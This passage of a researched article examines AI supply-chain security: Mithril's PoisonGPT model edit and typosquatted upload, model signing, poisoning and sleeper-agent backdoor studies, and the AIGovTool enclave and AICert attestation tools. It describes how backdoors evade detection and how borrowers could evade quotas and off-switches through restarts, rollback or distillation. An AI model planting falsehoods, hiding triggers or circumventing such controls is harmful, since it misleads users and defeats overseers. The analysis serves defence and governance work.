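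The benchmark makes this weaker evidence than it sounds. ToxiGen tests whether a model can tell hateful statements about minority groups from harmless ones, so there is little reason to expect a false answer about the moon landing to affect the score. The post also leaves out the two models' scores. If both were close to what guessing would produce, a small difference between them would mean little.

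The conclusion still holds, for a simpler reason. On a test of 1,000 factual questions that included one about the moon landing, getting that question wrong would lower the score by 0.1 percentage points. A tester has to guess which fact the attacker chose to alter, and a benchmark can reveal the change only if it includes a question about that fact and someone checks the individual answers.

The post's evidence does not fully support its claim that the edited model is accurate on every prompt except the target. Huynh and Hardouin report no test of related facts, such as who else walked on the moon or what Gagarin is famous for.

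### Hugging Face's response and the charge of advertising

Mithril uploaded the model to an account called "EleuterAI", which is EleutherAI without the "h". According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the page had a notice that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. The page had no warning that the model would give a false answer. People downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it.

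Huynh and Hardouin write that Hugging Face acted because Mithril had publicly admitted that the model was malicious. Neither side suggests that Hugging Face had found the edit itself. Hugging Face's *EleuterAI/gpt-j-6B* page later carried a notice that the repository had broken the site's terms and content guidelines. The edited model moved to Mithril's own account and appeared on Hugging Face's *Mithril Security* page.

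Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Vice that intentionally deceptive content was against the site's policy. She agreed with Mithril that the provenance of models and data was a key issue, and conceded that current ways of examining models could miss critical behaviour. But she called Mithril's framing "an advertisement for their company". She said the episode showed why developers should document their training data openly and connect it verifiably to the model. She also said Hugging Face's existing procedures would limit the reach of such an attack.

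Hugging Face also suggested practical measures, including safer file formats, better documentation and more user feedback, according to Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation* (2023). Safer file formats help against a different attack, in which opening a model file runs malicious code, but they don't stop someone from putting a false fact in the model's weights.

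The charge of advertising is fair, because the post mentions AICert, the tool Mithril was building as a remedy, before it describes the attack, and twice invites readers to join a waiting list. Vice called the project a "promotional stunt", but slightly overstated the case by reporting that Mithril was already selling AICert, which was an unreleased open-source tool. The commentator rhm2k (2023), in *Resonance for July 24, 2023*, found the argument about poisoned models convincing but the claims for AICert "pretty spectacular" and short on detail. That was reasonable at the time, because Mithril's post has only about a sentence on how AICert would work.

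Huynh told Vice that Mithril had been in touch with Hugging Face beforehand but had not mentioned the planned upload, because the model was "mostly an educational example with little impact". Responding to a complaint about marketing, he accepted that more coordination would have helped "to properly market our findings". He also thought it highly unlikely that anyone had left out the "h" by accident and used the model unknowingly. He was probably right, but his own post had warned that anyone looking for a language model could now pick up this one and spread falsehoods on a massive scale.

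### Identity and origin

PoisonGPT treated two questions about a model file as one: whether it is the file that the named developer released (its identity), and whether the stated data and code produced it (its origin).

The fake account exploited the lack of an identity check. Hugging Face lets an organisation verify its identity by proving it controls a web domain, but *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) had already found that few organisations did so and warned that impostors could take advantage. Huynh and Hardouin didn't consider the impersonation hard to stop, because it relied on a user's typing error and only EleutherAI's administrators could upload to the real account. They listed it as an optional step in the attack.

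A model's origin is harder to check. Suppose Mithril had published the edited model under its own name and described it as GPT-J-6B with some extra training on history textbooks. Mithril would not have impersonated anyone, and the file would have been the one it released, but the description would have been false. Users would have had no practical way to find out, because repeating a training run does not reliably reproduce the same weights.

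Mithril meant AICert for this second case, which it had described but not demonstrated. An ordinary digital signature could have stopped the attack that Mithril staged.

### What a signature proves

Google (2023) proposed in October that model developers adopt two tools from ordinary software security: Sigstore, a system for signing files, and SLSA, a framework for recording how someone built a program. A year after PoisonGPT, Millet still wrote in *AICert v1.0* that users lacked a reliable way to verify a model's identity and integrity. That has since changed for identity. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released the first stable version of its model-signing software (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). A standard format for the signatures followed in June.

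Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain the format. In use, it works like this:

1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model, including the weights and the configuration files.
2. It lists the hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest with a private key, and stores the result in a separate signature file.
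3. The user's software checks that the signature is valid and belongs to the publisher whom the user expects.
4. It hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest. Any mismatch makes the check fail.

Publishers don't have to manage a long-lived signing key. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which the model-sharing site Kaggle confirmed a model uploader's identity. Sigstore then issued a short-lived certificate for that identity and recorded the signing in a public log.

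If EleutherAI had signed GPT-J-6B and a school's software had required EleutherAI's signature, the edited copy would have failed at step 3. But Mithril could have signed its copy as "EleuterAI", and that signature would have been valid. Users therefore still have to check the signer's name, or use software that does it for them, so OpenSSF is a little too optimistic in writing that they no longer have to guess whether a model came from "Meta" or from a spoofed account.

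A signature of this kind does not establish which training data and code produced a model. Maruseac and colleagues call it a record of the model's "origin", but by that they mean its publisher. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes integrity claims from provenance claims. An integrity claim states that a model has a particular hash. A provenance claim states that a particular process produced the model from particular inputs. Both end with the words "as attested by identity A", so a developer can make a false claim about the training and still sign it with a genuine signature.

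The coalition accepts this, and answers that users who discover a false claim should trust that developer less in future. This works reasonably well for ordinary software from companies with reputations to protect, because outsiders can often discover the lie, but less well for claims about training data, because outsiders may never be able to test them.

Even signed claims about training were not yet available when the coalition published its guide in September 2025. The coalition expected future releases of OpenSSF's software to support them, and Maruseac and colleagues had also listed training-data sources among the details to add later. Model signing itself had made some progress by then, and Nvidia signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue.

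Hardware can instead sign the claim about training, so that users need not take the developer's word for it. Duddu's *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware* cites PoisonGPT to show that people can make false claims about models. He and his colleagues run the training in an enclave, which hashes the dataset, the configuration and the finished model, then signs the hashes together. They built one system for classifiers on Intel SGX and, in 2026, another for large generative models on Intel TDX. They report that producing a proof of training adds less than 5% to the running time. The guarantee holds only if the hardware maker is honest and nobody extracts the signing keys.

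The table compares what the two methods would show in four cases:

| Case | Developer's signature | Hardware-signed training record |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor publishes an edited copy under a similar name | Exposes the copy if the user checks for the real developer's name | No genuine record matches the edited weights |
| Someone alters the file after its release | Exposes the change | Exposes the change |
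| The real developer edits the model and misdescribes the training | Valid | No genuine record supports the description |
| The developer trains honestly on data that someone else has poisoned | Valid | Valid |

### Later evidence on poisoned models

Mithril edited a finished model, whereas much of the later research concerns harmful behaviour that a model picks up during training, such as the last case in the table. The best-known early example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

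Millet describes that paper as "building upon our findings", which overstates PoisonGPT's contribution. Anthropic's researchers used training instead of ROME, and their main result was that the behaviour survived safety training, which Mithril had not tested.

Hackaday's *It Only Takes A Handful Of Samples To Poison Any Size LLM* (2025) describes tests in which Anthropic and its partners planted a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger word "sudo" appeared. An attacker could place such documents on public websites and wait for a developer to collect them, without needing access to the developer's files.

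The headline's "any size" goes beyond the models tested, since the largest commercial models are far bigger. The experiment also didn't show that 250 documents could plant a convincing lie like Mithril's. Hackaday raises the same question and points out that tricking users into running unsafe code would be much worse than gibberish. The Independent quotes Anthropic's own warning that a trigger phrase could make a poisoned model leak sensitive data.

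Work on detecting backdoors has had mixed results. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* found that crude backdoors often damage a model so badly that nobody would deploy it. The study's own backdoored models, for instance, became much easier to manipulate with ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Even in these simple cases, the trigger was very hard to identify. The Register's *Three clues your LLM may be poisoned* describes a scanner that looks for signs of a backdoor, including an unusual "double triangle" in the model's attention, the mechanism by which it relates words to one another. The article still describes poisoning as extremely hard to detect.

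It is unclear whether such tools would have caught PoisonGPT. They look for a hidden phrase that changes a model's behaviour, but Mithril's model gave a wrong answer to an ordinary question without any such phrase.

A training record would not have shown that the 250 documents were poisoned either, but once somebody discovered this, investigators could use the record to find which models had used that dataset. The Coalition for Secure AI gives this as one reason to keep such records.

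## AIGovTool: leasing a model with a quota and an off-switch

PoisonGPT showed that users couldn't check how a model was made. AIGovTool, the first result of Mithril's work with FLI, addresses how owners can keep control of a finished model that runs on someone else's machine. FLI published the project on 30 November 2023. The fullest description of the mechanism is Mithril Security's blog article *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute*.

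### The custodian and the borrower

In the scenario, a custodian owns a powerful AI model and a borrower wants to run it on the borrower's own infrastructure, but the custodian does not trust the borrower with the weights.

Both of the usual arrangements put one party at risk. If the custodian keeps the model on its own servers and sells access over the internet, the borrower must send it data. If the custodian hands over the model, the borrower can keep its data in-house but can also copy the weights without the custodian's knowledge, which the Future of Life Institute calls trivial. Millet adds that the custodian cannot tell whether the borrower is misusing the model.

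AIGovTool places the model in an SGX enclave on the borrower's machine. It promises the custodian three guarantees:

- The borrower has no direct access to the weights.
- The custodian receives usage reports that it can trust, so that it knows how much computing the borrower does with the model.
- The custodian has an off-switch for inference that the borrower cannot remove.

FLI gave the example of the United States leasing advanced models to its allies. An ally's health ministry might refuse to send patient records to American servers, and the American government might refuse to export weights that the ally could alter, pass on or lose to spies. Under AIGovTool, the records and the weights would come together only inside the enclave.

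### Nine steps from delivery to shutdown

The system has three programs. The enclave server, which Mithril based on BlindAI, runs on the borrower's machine and holds the model. The custodian's server runs on the custodian's own premises, where it sends out the model, tracks its use and can cut it off. A client program lets end users, such as the borrower's staff, send queries to the enclave. Mithril Security describes the following workflow:

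1. The custodian ships the enclave server to the borrower.
2. The custodian starts its own server and sets a budget, which is the number of requests that the end user may make at first. The server then waits for the enclave to connect.
3. The enclave starts up without a model. It contacts the custodian's server and goes through remote attestation.
4. If the enclave passes, the custodian's server sends the model through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
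5. An end user sends a query to the enclave.
6. The enclave checks the budget. If the user is within it, the enclave runs the model and returns the answer.
7. If the budget has run out, the enclave asks the custodian's server for more.
8. The custodian approves or refuses.
9. The custodian can shut down its server at any time, after which every query to the enclave fails.

In AIGovTool, the model's owner checks an enclave before sending it the weights, just as BlindAI's users checked one before sending it their data.

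The protection depends on the custodian's server checking the enclave's program before sending it the model. The borrower owns the machine and could edit the program to skip the budget check, but the edited program would have a different hash, so the server would not send it the model. If the borrower waited for the model to arrive and then tried to edit the program, SGX should prevent any change to the running enclave. If the borrower stopped the enclave and started an edited version, the new enclave would start without a model and fail attestation.

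### A lease with three queries

Suppose a company leases a model that reads chest X-rays to a hospital, with a starting budget of three queries.

| Event | Result | Queries left |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital starts the enclave | The company's server checks the signature and the hash, and both are correct | 3 |
| The company's server sends the model | The enclave decrypts the model and loads it | 3 |
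| First X-ray | The hospital gets an answer | 2 |
| Second X-ray | The hospital gets an answer | 1 |
| Third X-ray | The hospital gets an answer | 0 |
| Fourth X-ray | The enclave asks for more queries, the company refuses, and the hospital gets no answer | 0 |
| The hospital pays for two more queries and sends the fourth X-ray again | The enclave asks again, the company approves two, and the hospital gets an answer | 1 |
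| The company shuts down its server | Nothing changes at the hospital until somebody sends a query | 1 |
| Fifth X-ray | The enclave cannot get approval, and the query fails | 1 |

At the end, the hospital still has a query it has paid for but cannot use. The off-switch overrides the quota, so the enclave must depend on the company's server even before the quota runs out.

### What Mithril demonstrated

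The demonstration ran in an SGX enclave on a third-generation Intel Xeon processor. It used COVIDNet, the chest X-ray classifier from Mithril Security's *Confidential Medical Image Analysis with COVID-Net and BlindAI*. Mithril showed that a user who reached the quota received no more answers, and that a user's queries failed when the custodian had shut down its server.

Those two events illustrate the quota and the off-switch. The demonstration did not include an attempt to steal the weights, so the first guarantee rests on the design of SGX and on the audit of BlindAI. That audit covered the base software before Mithril added the quota and the off-switch. Mithril says in its article on AIGovTool that it no longer maintains BlindAI, but FLI's page omits this.

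Mithril published the code with step-by-step instructions for running it on Azure virtual machines that support SGX, a practical choice because few people who might want to try the system own a suitable server. Someone who follows the instructions rents the machine from Microsoft and has no physical access to the processor. The Azure setup therefore reproduces the exchange of messages in FLI's scenario but not the borrower's physical control of the machine.

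Few outsiders seem to have used the code. Mithril Security (2023) created the public repository on 25 July and last changed it on 30 November, the day FLI published its page. By April 2025, the repository had seven stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), no public copies under other accounts and no open reports of problems. People can download code without leaving such traces, so others may have used it, but these figures give little reason to think that independent programmers had examined it closely.

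### The meter counts requests

FLI and Mithril promised reports on how much computing the borrower does, but the proof of concept counts requests. For an image classifier, the number of requests is a close measure of computing, because every X-ray takes roughly the same amount of work.

With a language model, the number of requests is a poor measure of the work done, because the work grows with the length of the prompt and the answer. The meter would show 1,000 for a thousand requests of 100 words each and also for a thousand requests of 10,000 words each, which contain 100 times as many words. A borrower could therefore stretch the quota by packing many questions into one long prompt. This would be fairly simple to fix, because the enclave handles every prompt and answer and could count words as well as requests.

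Even a better meter would not show what the borrower does with the answers. Millet presents AIGovTool as a response to misuse such as misinformation and cyberattacks, but a hundred requests for phishing emails use as much of the quota as a hundred requests for recipes. If the enclave keeps the queries secret from the custodian, as FLI hopes, the custodian has to learn of misuse some other way before it can decide to use the off-switch.

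Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, suggests requiring every query to pass through safety filters, access controls and logging inside the enclave, which could then refuse a dangerous request without showing it to the model's owner. Mithril Security writes that custodians could customise the access rules for other uses, but the rule in its proof of concept limited the number of queries.

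The quota also applies only to inference, not training. It limits how often a borrower can use one finished model, and it gives neither the custodian nor a regulator any information about models the borrower trains on its other machines. Enforcing a rule that applies above a certain amount of training computation would need a different tool. FLI and Mithril turned to training in their second project, AICert.

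### Where the enclave keeps the count

Mithril describes the budget check in two ways. In the overview of the demonstration, the enclave checks with the custodian's server before each inference. In the nine-step workflow, the enclave checks the budget itself and contacts the server only when the budget has run out. Mithril does not say in either description which machine stores the running count.

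The enclave probably contacts the server for every query, or at least monitors whether the connection is still open, because Mithril writes that any further query fails after a shutdown. If the enclave kept its own count and contacted the server only at zero, it would not have detected the shutdown, and the hospital with one query left would have received an answer to its fifth X-ray. In either case, the enclave could still store the count.

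Where the count is stored matters most after a restart, which Mithril's article does not cover. Based on the rest of the design, a new enclave starts without a model, so it has to pass attestation and receive the weights again. BlindAI kept no data after an enclave shut down. In its reply to Quarkslab's audit, Mithril Security (2023) called this "a nice property" and said it would like to keep it. If AIGovTool works the same way, a restart also erases any count held only in the enclave's memory.

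The effect on the quota would then depend on the custodian's server. If the server keeps a permanent record for each borrower, a hospital that had one query left before the restart still has one afterwards. If the server gives the starting budget to every enclave that passes attestation, the hospital can use its three queries, restart the enclave and receive three more. It could also get extra queries by running two enclaves at once, since both would contain the same program and produce the same hash. The custodian's server would receive each new attestation, so an employee who watched the log would notice, but an automatic server would detect the repeats only if it were programmed to check for them.

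Saving the count on the borrower's disk would preserve it through a restart but create another weakness. Even if the enclave encrypted the file so that the borrower could not edit it, the borrower could copy the file while three queries were left, use them, and then restore the copy. This is called a rollback attack. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, includes a defence. Before protected information leaves the system, the proposed design checks a usage record that resists rollback where necessary. It also deducts from the allowance in one indivisible step, which should prevent a well-timed crash from producing an uncounted answer.

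A simpler solution is for AIGovTool to keep the count of remaining queries on the custodian's server, which the borrower cannot tamper with and the enclave already needs in order to work. If the server subtracts each query before approving it, the borrower cannot gain extra queries by restarting the enclave, running duplicates or restoring old files.

### An off-switch that works by withholding permission

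AIGovTool's enclave needs the custodian's approval to keep running the model and stops if none arrives, so a borrower who cuts the network connection also stops the model. An ordinary remote off-switch relies on a stop command, which a borrower who controls the network could block.

The borrower cannot easily forge an approval either. The encrypted connection runs from the custodian's server into the enclave, so the borrower's machine carries messages it cannot read or alter. Resending a recorded approval should also fail, because TLS rejects repeated messages within a connection and each new connection uses new keys.

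The drawback is that the enclave cannot distinguish a deliberate shutdown from a power cut, a software crash or a damaged cable. In every case, the hospital loses its X-ray model, possibly in the middle of a shift. An attacker could disrupt the hospital just by knocking the company's server offline, and if that server supported 50 hospitals, all of them would lose the model at once. Mithril's workflow has no backup server and no grace period.

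A custodian could soften this by giving permission for a fixed time. If permission lasted 24 hours, a hospital could keep using the model through a short outage, but a borrower the custodian wanted to stop could also continue for up to a day. The enclave would also need a clock that the borrower could not set back. How long permission should last depends on what the model can do. A day's delay hardly matters for an X-ray classifier, but it might matter a good deal for a model that can plan cyberattacks.

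*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of independent "security blocks" into each AI chip. The blocks would check the signature on a licence and use fresh random numbers to stop anyone from reusing an old one. Their large number is meant to defeat even an attacker who can physically tamper with the chip. Petrie's switch would control use of the chip for any model, whereas AIGovTool's disables one leased model and leaves the borrower free to run others on the same machine. Petrie's design requires new chips, but AIGovTool ran on processors that Intel was already selling.

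The claim that the borrower cannot remove the off-switch is reasonable as long as SGX is secure and the enclave's program has no exploitable bug. But the switch only stops the model from answering queries. Mithril does not mention any step that deletes the model, so a borrower could leave the enclave running with the weights in its encrypted memory. If somebody later found a way to read that memory, they could take the weights even though the custodian had switched off the model.

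### Copying a model from its answers

The enclave is supposed to stop the borrower from reading the weights, but it cannot stop them from collecting the answers they pay for. The borrower can send many queries, save each one with its answer, and use these pairs to train a second model to give similar answers. Researchers call this distillation.

If the hospital has 20,000 old X-rays and a large enough quota, it can have the leased model label all of them and then train its own classifier on the labels. Each answer from a language model contains more information than a label. At 100,000 answers a month and 300 words per answer, a borrower would collect 30 million words of training text monthly. A copy trained this way would probably be weaker than the original and would do best on the kinds of questions the borrower had asked, but that may be all the borrower needs.

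The quota offers some defence against copying, since it limits how much training data the borrower can collect, but it limits honest work just as much. A ministry that wants to use a language model for its daily business needs a large quota, and so does a borrower who wants to copy the model. The custodian cannot easily tell the two apart if the borrower's queries are private, and that privacy is what makes the lease acceptable to the borrower.

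Later designs have not removed this problem. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* says it does not generally prevent distillation, and it does not restrict the ordinary answers that a model legitimately gives. It aims to make unauthorised or excessive release of protected information harder. FLI and Mithril similarly promised only that the weights would not be "directly accessible" to the borrower. Neither source reports a test of how many answers a borrower would need to make a useful copy, so it is unknown how well the quota protects against copying.

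This weakens the case for leasing models to a country that the custodian regards as a possible rival. The enclave would force that country to spend time and money imitating the model instead of copying a file, but it would not permanently prevent the country from acquiring the model's abilities.

### Digital rights management for AI

Publishers and film companies use digital rights management (DRM) to control what customers do with books and films they have paid for. Mithril Security describes the enclave as "an AI DRM for the custodian" and writes that the custodian should always be in control. Millet also calls the system DRM. The company meant this as a selling point, but many customers dislike DRM, and their usual complaints apply more strongly here.

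The main complaint is that the custodian has too much power over the borrower. The borrower supplies the machine and pays for the electricity, but the custodian controls the program that runs on the machine. Once a hospital has reorganised its work around a model, the custodian can raise the price at the next extension of the quota, and the hospital has little choice but to pay. The custodian can also use the off-switch without giving a reason, so it could use a tool intended for emergencies to put pressure on the hospital in a dispute over fees. If the custodian goes bankrupt and its server shuts down, the model stops even though nobody decided to stop it.

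The stakes are higher in FLI's example, because an ally that ran its tax office or air defences on a leased American model would give Washington leverage in every later dispute, including those unrelated to AI. That is a strong reason for an ally to prefer a weaker model with public weights, which no foreign government can switch off.

FLI answers that the two sides agree on the terms. It presents the enclave as a way for parties whose interests may conflict to work together, and nobody has to sign the lease. The borrower may also benefit, because its data can stay confidential. In Mithril Security's *Bringing Transparency and Privacy in AI*, Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, hopes that hardware-backed governance can protect users' privacy, developers' intellectual property and the public interest "all at the same time". The same page quotes Louis Combaldieu, whose company Auxlia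 makes AI that detects dangerous objects at airports. He praises Mithril for letting Auxlia install its model on-premise without risking its intellectual property. Combaldieu speaks as a model owner, and Mithril chose the quotation for its own website, so the quotation is not evidence that borrowers were content.

The strength of FLI's answer depends on what the borrower would otherwise have. The lease takes away a great deal compared with owning a copy of the weights, but very little compared with an ordinary online AI service, whose provider can also raise prices or close an account and can usually read the prompts. Consent also means more when the borrower has a choice. A hospital can compare several makers of X-ray software, but a small country that wants one of the most capable models may find only a few sellers, all of them in one or two countries.

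The technology does not require such a one-sided arrangement. The enclave runs whatever program the parties agree on, and both can use attestation to verify that it is running. A borrower could insist on a program that keeps answering queries for 30 days after the last approval, or one that stops only when the custodian and a neutral third party both withdraw permission. Mithril's proof of concept left every decision about the quota and shutdown to the custodian, although Millet later listed ownership by several parties among planned improvements.

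### Whether the borrower's data stays private

The promise of privacy is an important part of the defence against the DRM complaint, but the nine steps do not guarantee it. They describe how the enclave proves itself to the custodian. The borrower needs proof too, because the custodian supplies the program that handles the borrower's data, and that program has an encrypted connection to the custodian's server. A dishonest custodian could write the program to send every X-ray to that server. SGX would still work as intended, and the encryption would prevent the hospital from seeing what was sent.

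Gloria Z argues that when one party writes the code and another supplies the data, the data supplier has to find out whether the code protects the data or collects it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* likewise treats the confidentiality of users' data and of the model as separate aspects of the problem.

A borrower could do this checking because Mithril published AIGovTool's code under an open licence. The borrower also controls the network, so it could measure the outgoing traffic. An approval message needs only a few hundred bytes, far fewer than an X-ray image, so a hospital would probably notice if its scans were leaving. A ministry using a language model would find this harder, since a short text prompt could pass for part of an approval.

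The model is harder to check than the program. The enclave starts without a model, so the hash it reports at that point covers the program but not the weights, which arrive later. None of the nine steps shows the borrower which model the custodian has sent. A custodian could send a cheaper model than the one in the contract, or one that contains a planted falsehood, as PoisonGPT did, and the borrower would have to discover this from the model's answers.

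More recent designs give the borrower a larger role. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the parties agree in advance on the signed software, the network connections it may open and the rules for keeping logs. For sensitive data, they may add a source code review or an outside audit. The borrower decides which data goes in and where the answers go. The model provider distributes the weights in encrypted form, and a separate authority releases the key only to software that passes attestation. Distributing encrypted weights is also more practical for large models, because after a restart the borrower needs only a new key, whereas an AIGovTool custodian has to send the whole model again.

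### Speed and hardware attacks

FLI said AIGovTool might not be ready for use because hardware attacks still needed a remedy and because the prototype ran on Intel CPUs, which limited its speed.

Slowness mattered little for COVIDNet, a small model that looks at one image at a time, but it matters far more for the powerful models in FLI's scenario, which need GPUs. Gloria Z notes that early protected environments such as SGX also had little memory and needed specially written software. FLI knew in 2023 that better hardware was coming and named Nvidia's H100 as a chip with suitable features. In the summer of 2024, Millet still described AIGovTool as a proof of concept that worked only with SGX.

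Hardware attacks threaten all three guarantees together. If the borrower can read the enclave's memory, it can copy the weights and run them elsewhere, without the meter or off-switch. If it can extract the keys that sign attestations, it can get the custodian's server to send the model to an ordinary program.

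## AICert: tying a fine-tuned model to its training inputs

FLI and Mithril's second project, AICert, deals with how a model is trained, whereas AIGovTool controls a finished model. Aguirre and Millet presented AICert on 23 July 2024. A developer who fine-tunes a model with AICert receives the new weights and a signed file that lists the base model, data, settings and amount of computing used to produce those weights. Aguirre and Millet call this file an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), after the parts list for a manufactured product. The US Army had asked companies for information about such a document in November 2023 for Project Linchpin, an AI programme.

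The tool, AICert, is older than Mithril's project with FLI. ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the AICert repository to 4 July 2023, the same month as PoisonGPT. Mithril had decided by that autumn not to launch the tool as a product, but it later resumed work on it with FLI's support. The last change to the code came on 25 June 2024, four weeks before FLI's article. Millet announced the result as version 1.0, but the repository has no numbered releases, so anyone who wants to rebuild that version has to work out which state of the code he meant.

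### Why an auditor cannot just repeat the training

*AICert*, Mithril Security's product page, explains that rerunning the training and comparing the weights fails as a check on a developer's account, because software and hardware both introduce randomness. Training programs shuffle the data and often start from random values, but a developer can manage this software randomness by recording the starting point of the random number generator and reusing it.

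Variation caused by the hardware is harder to remove. A GPU adds many numbers at once, and the order in which it combines them can vary from run to run. The order affects the result because computers round after each addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real GPUs keep more digits, but training involves an enormous number of sums, and each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences can grow.

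An auditor who reran the training and got different weights could not tell whether the developer had lied or rounding errors had differed between the runs. Engineers can force a GPU to add numbers in a fixed order, which slows training somewhat, but the auditor would then need matching hardware and software.

AICert therefore makes a record during training. The record is useful only if the developer cannot tamper with the system that makes it, so AICert trains the model on a locked-down server like the one Mithril had built for BlindLlama, with a vTPM to measure the software.

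### A run with TinyLlama

The README in Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), the code repository, uses a small example. The base model is TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights. The training data are 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with model answers. A run goes like this:

1. The developer runs a script that builds a disk image with Mithril OS, the AICert server and Axolotl, an open-source program for fine-tuning. The script uploads the image to Azure and saves the register values that a machine running it should report. One image serves for many runs.
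2. The developer writes a configuration file that names the base model and the dataset. Each name ends in a 40-digit hash that pins one exact version, so a later change by the publisher cannot slip into the training.
3. The command `aicert finetune` starts an Azure virtual machine, by default one with an Nvidia A100 GPU.
4. The developer's client program asks the machine for a quote and compares it with the saved values. If they differ, it disconnects. If they match, it sends the configuration file through attested TLS.
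5. The server downloads the pinned model and dataset, hashes them, and has the vTPM fold the hashes into a register.
6. Axolotl trains the model in a container without any outside connection, so it cannot fetch material that the server has not recorded.
7. The server hashes the finished weights and records them in another register.
8. The vTPM signs a quote with all the register values, and the server returns the weights and the AIBOM.
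9. Anyone who has the AIBOM can run `aicert verify`, which checks it and prints the model, dataset, settings and compute figure.

According to the product page, developers would be able to bring their own training code, but the system in the README has Axolotl built in and takes a configuration file. This gives developers less freedom but makes a certificate much easier to check, because every run uses the same training program and outsiders have to inspect it only once.

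### Which register holds what

Two pages of documentation, Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* and Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, explain how the vTPM's registers divide up the record. Together with the README, they give this picture:

| Register | What it records | How a user checks it |
|---|---|---|
| PCRs 0 to 4, 12 and 13 | The firmware, operating system and start-up options, as in BlindLlama's second version | The software compares them with known values |
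| PCR 14 | The base model and other inputs | By hand |
| PCR 15 | The server's TLS certificate | By hand |
| PCR 8 | The outputs, including the finished weights | By hand |

The documentation is inconsistent about which registers hold the inputs and outputs. The page on attestation assigns the inputs to PCR 14 and the outputs to PCR 8, but also puts them in "the last two PCRs". A TPM has 24 registers, according to Intel's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) event logs* (2024), so the last two would be PCRs 22 and 23. The overview says that PCRs 0 to 13 change at start-up, which would include PCR 8. If start-up software did write to PCR 8, the register's final value would depend on more than the outputs, because a register accumulates everything it receives. The wording is probably just loose, since the README's sample file of expected values covers PCRs 0 to 4, 12 and 13, which suggests that the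 other three are empty until AICert uses them.

The instructions for checking by hand have a similar problem. According to them, users should expect SHA-256 hashes for code on GitHub and SHA-1 hashes for other input files. These seem to be reversed, since GitHub normally identifies versions of code by SHA-1 and files are usually hashed with SHA-256. The README pins the model and dataset by SHA-1, an old hash function that is a poor choice for a new security tool because researchers have constructed two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!*, the documentation's front page, also lists GPU support as "coming soon", although the README's default machine has a GPU. Mithril evidently didn't update all the pages for the new version. These errors don't break the mechanism, but users who have to check three registers by hand need correct instructions.

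After start-up, the vTPM records whatever hashes the server sends, without observing the training itself. A dishonest server could train on one dataset and send the hash of another, so the entries for inputs and outputs are only as trustworthy as the program that made them. PCR 4 helps identify that program, as does a list of container identifiers that the build script saves for comparison. Someone then has to read the published code to confirm that it hashes the same files it trains on. Mithril acknowledges that people must inspect AICert itself, from the operating system to the server.

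*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) criticises systems that measure software only at the start, because that measurement doesn't show what happens later in training. AICert improves on this by also hashing the inputs and the finished weights, but it records nothing in between. That is probably enough when one fixed program does the whole job on one machine. It would not be enough for federated learning, the setting of *VerifiableFL*, in which several organisations train a shared model on their own data over many rounds. A participant could skip the step that removes personal information in a single round without changing its start-up measurement.

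### How much computing went into the model

The AIBOM also includes a figure for the computing used in the fine-tuning. AICert takes it from the trainer in Transformers, the Hugging Face software library on which Axolotl relies. The trainer does not count the chip's operations one by one. By default it uses a rule of thumb:

`operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens`

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training data. For each token, the model does about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more, which gives a factor of six. The estimate is rough because the trainer by default doesn't count the table that turns words into numbers, and because the factor of six applies only if the developer trains every weight.

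The README does not give the length of the Alpaca examples. At an assumed 150 tokens each, 2,000 examples contain 300,000 tokens, so one pass through the data takes about

`6 × 1.1 billion × 300,000 ≈ 2 × 10^15 operations`

An A100 at its advertised peak of about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second would finish this in six or seven seconds, but in practice a GPU spends much of its time waiting for data. Mithril considered estimating the number of operations by multiplying peak speed by running time, but rejected this method as less accurate. If the job took a minute, the method would give about 1.9 × 10^16 operations, more than nine times the trainer's figure.

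Mithril's choice is sensible for describing an honest run, but the cruder method has an advantage for enforcing a limit because its ceiling also covers any work the GPU did outside the trainer. The documentation also does not say which register covers AICert's figure. If none does, someone could change the number in the file without invalidating the vTPM's signature.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The TinyLlama fine-tuning run would have to go through its data about five billion times to reach that threshold. Nobody would regulate a toy example, but it shows how little of a model's history the certificate covers. TinyLlama's developers trained the base model on three trillion tokens, which is why its full name includes "3T". By the same rule, that took about 2 × 10^22 operations, ten million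 times as many as the fine-tuning. AICert works only for fine-tuning, so a regulator would still have to rely on the developers' own account of the base model's training.

### What a matching hash establishes

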